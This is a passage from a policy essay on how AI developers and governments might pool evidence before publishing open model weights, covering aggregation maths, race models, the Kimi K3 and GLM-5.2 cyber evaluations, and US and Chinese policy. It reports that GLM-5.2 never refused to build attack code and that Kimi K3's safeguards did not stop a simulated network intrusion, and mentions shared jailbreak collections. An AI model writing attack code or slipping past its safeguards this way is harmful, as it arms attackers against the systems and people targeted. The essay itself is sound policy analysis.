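That result assumes careful bidders. Kagel and Levin tested it in the laboratory by announcing the lowest of the bidders' private estimates. The seller's revenue rose in small groups, as the theory predicts. It fell in large groups, where bidders had been paying too much, because the announcement helped the most optimistic bidders see their mistake, which is the useful effect for model releases.

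Suppose an outside evaluator publishes one test of the capability that is as accurate as each developer's own test and independent of the developers' tests. Each of the four naive developers averages the public result with its own estimate and releases if the average is positive. Mistaken releases fall from 49.9% to 21%, while 99.4% of good releases still go ahead. The developers don't have to share anything or trust each other, and a newcomer can use the public result too.

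Oil companies also pool information by bidding jointly. If the four developers formed two pairs, and each pair released whenever the average of its two estimates was positive, at least one pair would release 15% of the time when V is −1 and 99.4% of the time when V is +1. The average gain would be 0.42, about the same as with four careful developers, even though neither pair shades its estimates.

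Oil companies that bid jointly have a better reason to be honest with each other than AI developers do. Each partner owns a share of the tract and loses money if the others mislead it, whereas AI developers remain rivals after they share information, and other people bear most of the harm from a mistaken release. Geological data is also harmless in itself, unlike the details of a cyberattack. And joint bidding can hurt the seller by reducing competition, which is why the United States has since 1975 barred the largest oil producers from bidding together for offshore leases.

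### Evidence, estimates and decisions

Developers can pool their evidence, their estimates or the decision itself. They could share test results and methods, so that each reaches its own conclusion from more evidence. They could instead share only their conclusions, such as an estimate of the harm with a range around it. Or they could agree in advance to accept the decision of a joint vote or a regulator.

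Evidence is the most informative thing to share, because it shows which estimates rest on the same source. Suppose three of the four developers relied on the same test and made the same error, while the fourth used an independent test. A simple average of their estimates counts the shared test three times and leads to a mistaken release in 10% of cases when V is −1. Developers that could see the evidence would give the two tests equal weight, which would lower that rate to 8%.

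Records of a model's dangerous behavior are the most dangerous evidence to share, because a record of a model breaking into a system may contain a working attack. A trusted evaluator can reduce the danger by examining the evidence and reporting only its conclusions, though the developers then have to rely on the evaluator's judgment.

It is easier for a developer to leave worrying test records out of what it shares than to fabricate a full set. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting, since companies will otherwise limit what they share. This separation makes companies more candid, but a regulator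 may not learn about a dangerous result before release.

Estimates are safer to share because a single number gives little help to an attacker, but they are much easier to falsify. In the original example, the other three estimates add up to −25, so the first developer could make the average positive by reporting anything above +25. A company that sells closed models could exaggerate just as easily in the other direction.

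Using the median, the midpoint between the two middle estimates, largely solves this problem. Here the median is also −5.5, and it stays there no matter how high an estimate the first developer reports. The median is only slightly less accurate than the average. In the running example, acting on the median of four honest estimates leads to a mistaken release in about 3% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the average. An independent body could collect sealed estimates and publish only the median and the spread.

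Pooling evidence or estimates helps only if the most optimistic developer takes part or at least listens. Suppose three developers act on their average while the fourth ignores them and naively acts on its own estimate. When V is −1, at least one developer then releases in 19% of cases, and most of these mistakes come from the outsider. If the outsider accepted the average of all four estimates, the figure would return to 2.3%.

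Only a joint decision can stop a developer that has seen all the evidence and still wants to publish. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project to cool the climate when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the other four might exclude that nation, because it would influence their choices without giving up any of its own freedom. This seems fair, but a developer excluded from a vote on open weights could still publish. The other developers would need a way to enforce the result or a benefit they could withhold.

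Competition law is likely to be the largest obstacle to joint decisions, because rivals who agree not to offer a product may be protecting their prices rather than the public. Sharing safety findings is easier to defend, but the rules there are also unclear. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, asked Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Sharing estimates of V raises a further problem, because the benefit side could reveal a company's commercial plans. Companies could avoid some of the risk by exchanging only estimates of harm and leaving any decision that binds them all to a public authority.

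### When rivals learn how close they are

Sharing evidence about a dangerous capability also tells competitors how advanced each developer is. This can make a race safer or more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful military technology. State *i* starts with a capability xᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1, which lowers its performance to

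kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ

The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

e^(m kᵢ) / (e^(m kᵢ) + e^(m kⱼ))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, both states are equally likely to win, and when m is very large, the state with even a tiny lead in performance wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability sᵢ and otherwise causes a disaster that destroys all value for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − η if its rival does, where η measures how much it minds losing.

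States compete less when public information reveals that they are far apart, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. But they cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. In an extremely decisive race, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 0.09 gives 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if the leader wins.

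Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, the change comes at a decisiveness of m = 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, states that can see each other's capabilities take fewer risks on average than states that know only their own. Risk is lowest when states don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

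Their historical examples suggest that better information could either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was behind in space, and it hurried to launch its own satellite, which it did within four months.

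Winning is probably less decisive in the markets for AI models than in a race for a new weapon, because several companies can sell or publish models at once. That favours openness about capabilities, but the race model concerns safety during development and has little direct bearing on publishing weights. Governments that see AI as a route to military superiority may regard the race as more decisive than companies do. Where that is a concern, an evaluator could tell each developer about the harm its own model might cause without ranking it against its rivals.

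### Existing arrangements and proposals

The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that outside evidence can arrive before a developer releases a model's weights. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The two governments' institutes released their results on the 23rd, when Moonshot could still have changed its mind.

They used ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws come from the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, then the leading open model for cyber tasks. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the network's designers had deliberately included a route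 for the attacker.

The institutes had less evidence than they would have had a few weeks later. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. AISI planned to repeat its full comparison of open models once the weights were public, which was too late to affect the release.

The results also did not settle whether to publish the weights. A supporter of release could point out that Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models, and an opponent could point out that it was ahead of every open one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quoted AISI's warning that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Moonshot had no obligation to act on any of this, and it published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight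 AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

Most of CAISI's published assessments of Chinese open models have come after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI likewise evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it.

One advantage of testing after release is that evaluators can examine exactly what users have. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but in ten practical tasks it never refused to develop attack code. Z.ai had published no results on cyber benchmarks, so this was new information. It came too late to inform the release of GLM-5.2, but other developers could use it to judge the marginal risk of their next models.

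The Frontier Model Forum is the closest developers have come to pooling evidence. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, companies have exchanged, among other things, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and used them to improve their own systems.

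Members can exchange this information before a release, but the agreement limits them to nine uses of it, such as improving evaluations and safeguards. Deciding jointly whether to publish a model is not one of those uses. No Chinese developer belongs to the forum, although Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. The forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, and including even one or two of them could matter more than deeper cooperation among the six members.

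In Anthropic's reply to the industry letter, Dario Amodei went further and called for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, could be exempt. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement.

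Amodei does not name a test result that would prevent publication, so testing could be compulsory without its result being binding. Compulsory testing would still give every developer, including the most optimistic, outside evidence before it decided. If the rule also set a limit on acceptable harm, the release decision would be shared rather than left to each developer.

The American government has chosen a voluntary system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order rules out using these provisions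 to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

The White House framework for testing AI models does not appear to cover the developers that matter most here. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework would exempt open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open models made by American companies. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the government finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September.

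The government has used stronger powers against a closed developer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. Nobody could have disabled published weights. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) also argues that a series of Supreme Court decisions has left only a narrow path for any federal rule on open models.

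China may be moving towards some control over AI models before their release. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. If officials applied that licensing process to new weights, they could review a model before publication. But the simplified process could become a formality, and preventing misuse is only one of the draft's aims.

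| Arrangement | Does it come before the weights are public? | Does it bind the most optimistic developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation of Kimi K3 | Yes, by a few days | No |
| CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | It can | No, and Chinese developers are not members |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes | Every developer would face testing if all countries joined, but he sets no limit on harm |
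| American access framework | Yes, for the closed models it covers | No, it is voluntary and reportedly exempts open models |
| China's draft export controls | Possibly | Only developers in China, if officials adopt and enforce them |

The Kimi K3 evaluation suggests an inexpensive improvement. Moonshot and Z.ai have each launched a model on their own servers before publishing its weights. If developers made this gap a fixed period of several weeks and gave evaluators confidential access to the weights at the start, full results could arrive before the decision to publish them. The developer would still be free to publish, but it would know what others had found.

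### When each nation decides

Bostrom and colleagues warn that if each nation follows its own laws, the unilateralist's curse recurs among governments. Anyone in the world can download an open model, so one country's permission can be enough to make it available everywhere.

Suppose each government pools its evidence well enough to have a typical error of 0.5, which is as accurate as four developers together, and that governments err independently. When V is −1, a single government wrongly allows release in 2.3% of cases. The chance that at least one government wrongly allows release is 4.5% with two governments and 21% with ten. National review therefore works fairly well while only a few countries have developers at the frontier, but becomes less reliable as more countries do.

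Governments also differ in what they want. Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). It has not, so he infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, and they challenge the high prices of American companies that benefit from US controls on chip exports to China.

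Some of the risks may also look smaller to Chinese officials. Webster doubts they fear that dissidents will use open models against the government, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change their minds. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for openness in AI and for keeping it secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

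The United States can hardly call this a purely Chinese problem if it exempts its own companies' open models from review. Each government can argue that holding back a model would only give the market to the other country. That argument has some merit, as it does between companies, but if both governments accept it, neither will hold back a harmful model.

Agreement will be easiest where the United States and China both expect harm. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, since preventing them is in China's interest too. Governments already do some of the technical work together. In July 2026, AISI reported that an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI had met in Seoul to continue developing common practices. But secrecy could hinder cooperation. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear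 whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments.

### The case against deciding together

Pooling doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. When V is −1, a group that acts on the average of four estimates mistakenly releases in 10% of cases if errors are correlated at 0.5, compared with 2.3% if they are independent. If every developer overestimates V by 1, the average is as likely to be positive as negative when V is −1, so the group releases half of these harmful capabilities, regardless of its size.

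Four naive developers with the same bias would release 94% of them, so pooling still helps. But repeated pooling could make errors more similar if developers that exchange tests and read each other's conclusions stop looking for different kinds of evidence. Developers would limit this by recording their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

Joint decisions also let developers vote for their own interests. Suppose three of the four developers sell access to closed models and would each lose 2 if the capability became free. If they count that loss when they vote, the three-of-four rule approves only 6% of releases when V is +1, compared with 88% when developers care only about V. Conversely, if three developers would each gain 1 from a release, the rule approves 18% of harmful releases instead of 1.4%.

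Leaving the decision to a government avoids a cartel but concentrates power in another way. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June executive order for relying on broad presidential discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking and judicial review. Officials with that much freedom could favour a company for political reasons or block one that had offended them. When the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision was based on evidence or favouritism.

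The people most affected by a decision may have no say in it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three agents able to act favour doing so, while almost all of the millions of people affected are opposed. A vote among developers would have the same weakness, because it would exclude hospitals that might be attacked, as well as small companies and researchers that depend on open models. These groups would not all agree on whether to release a model.

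Developers and evaluators know more than the public about what a model can do, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept. Evaluators could pool evidence about the harm, while a public process, open to challenge, sets the limit on acceptable harm in advance. The public could then debate that limit without seeing the dangerous details of any particular model.
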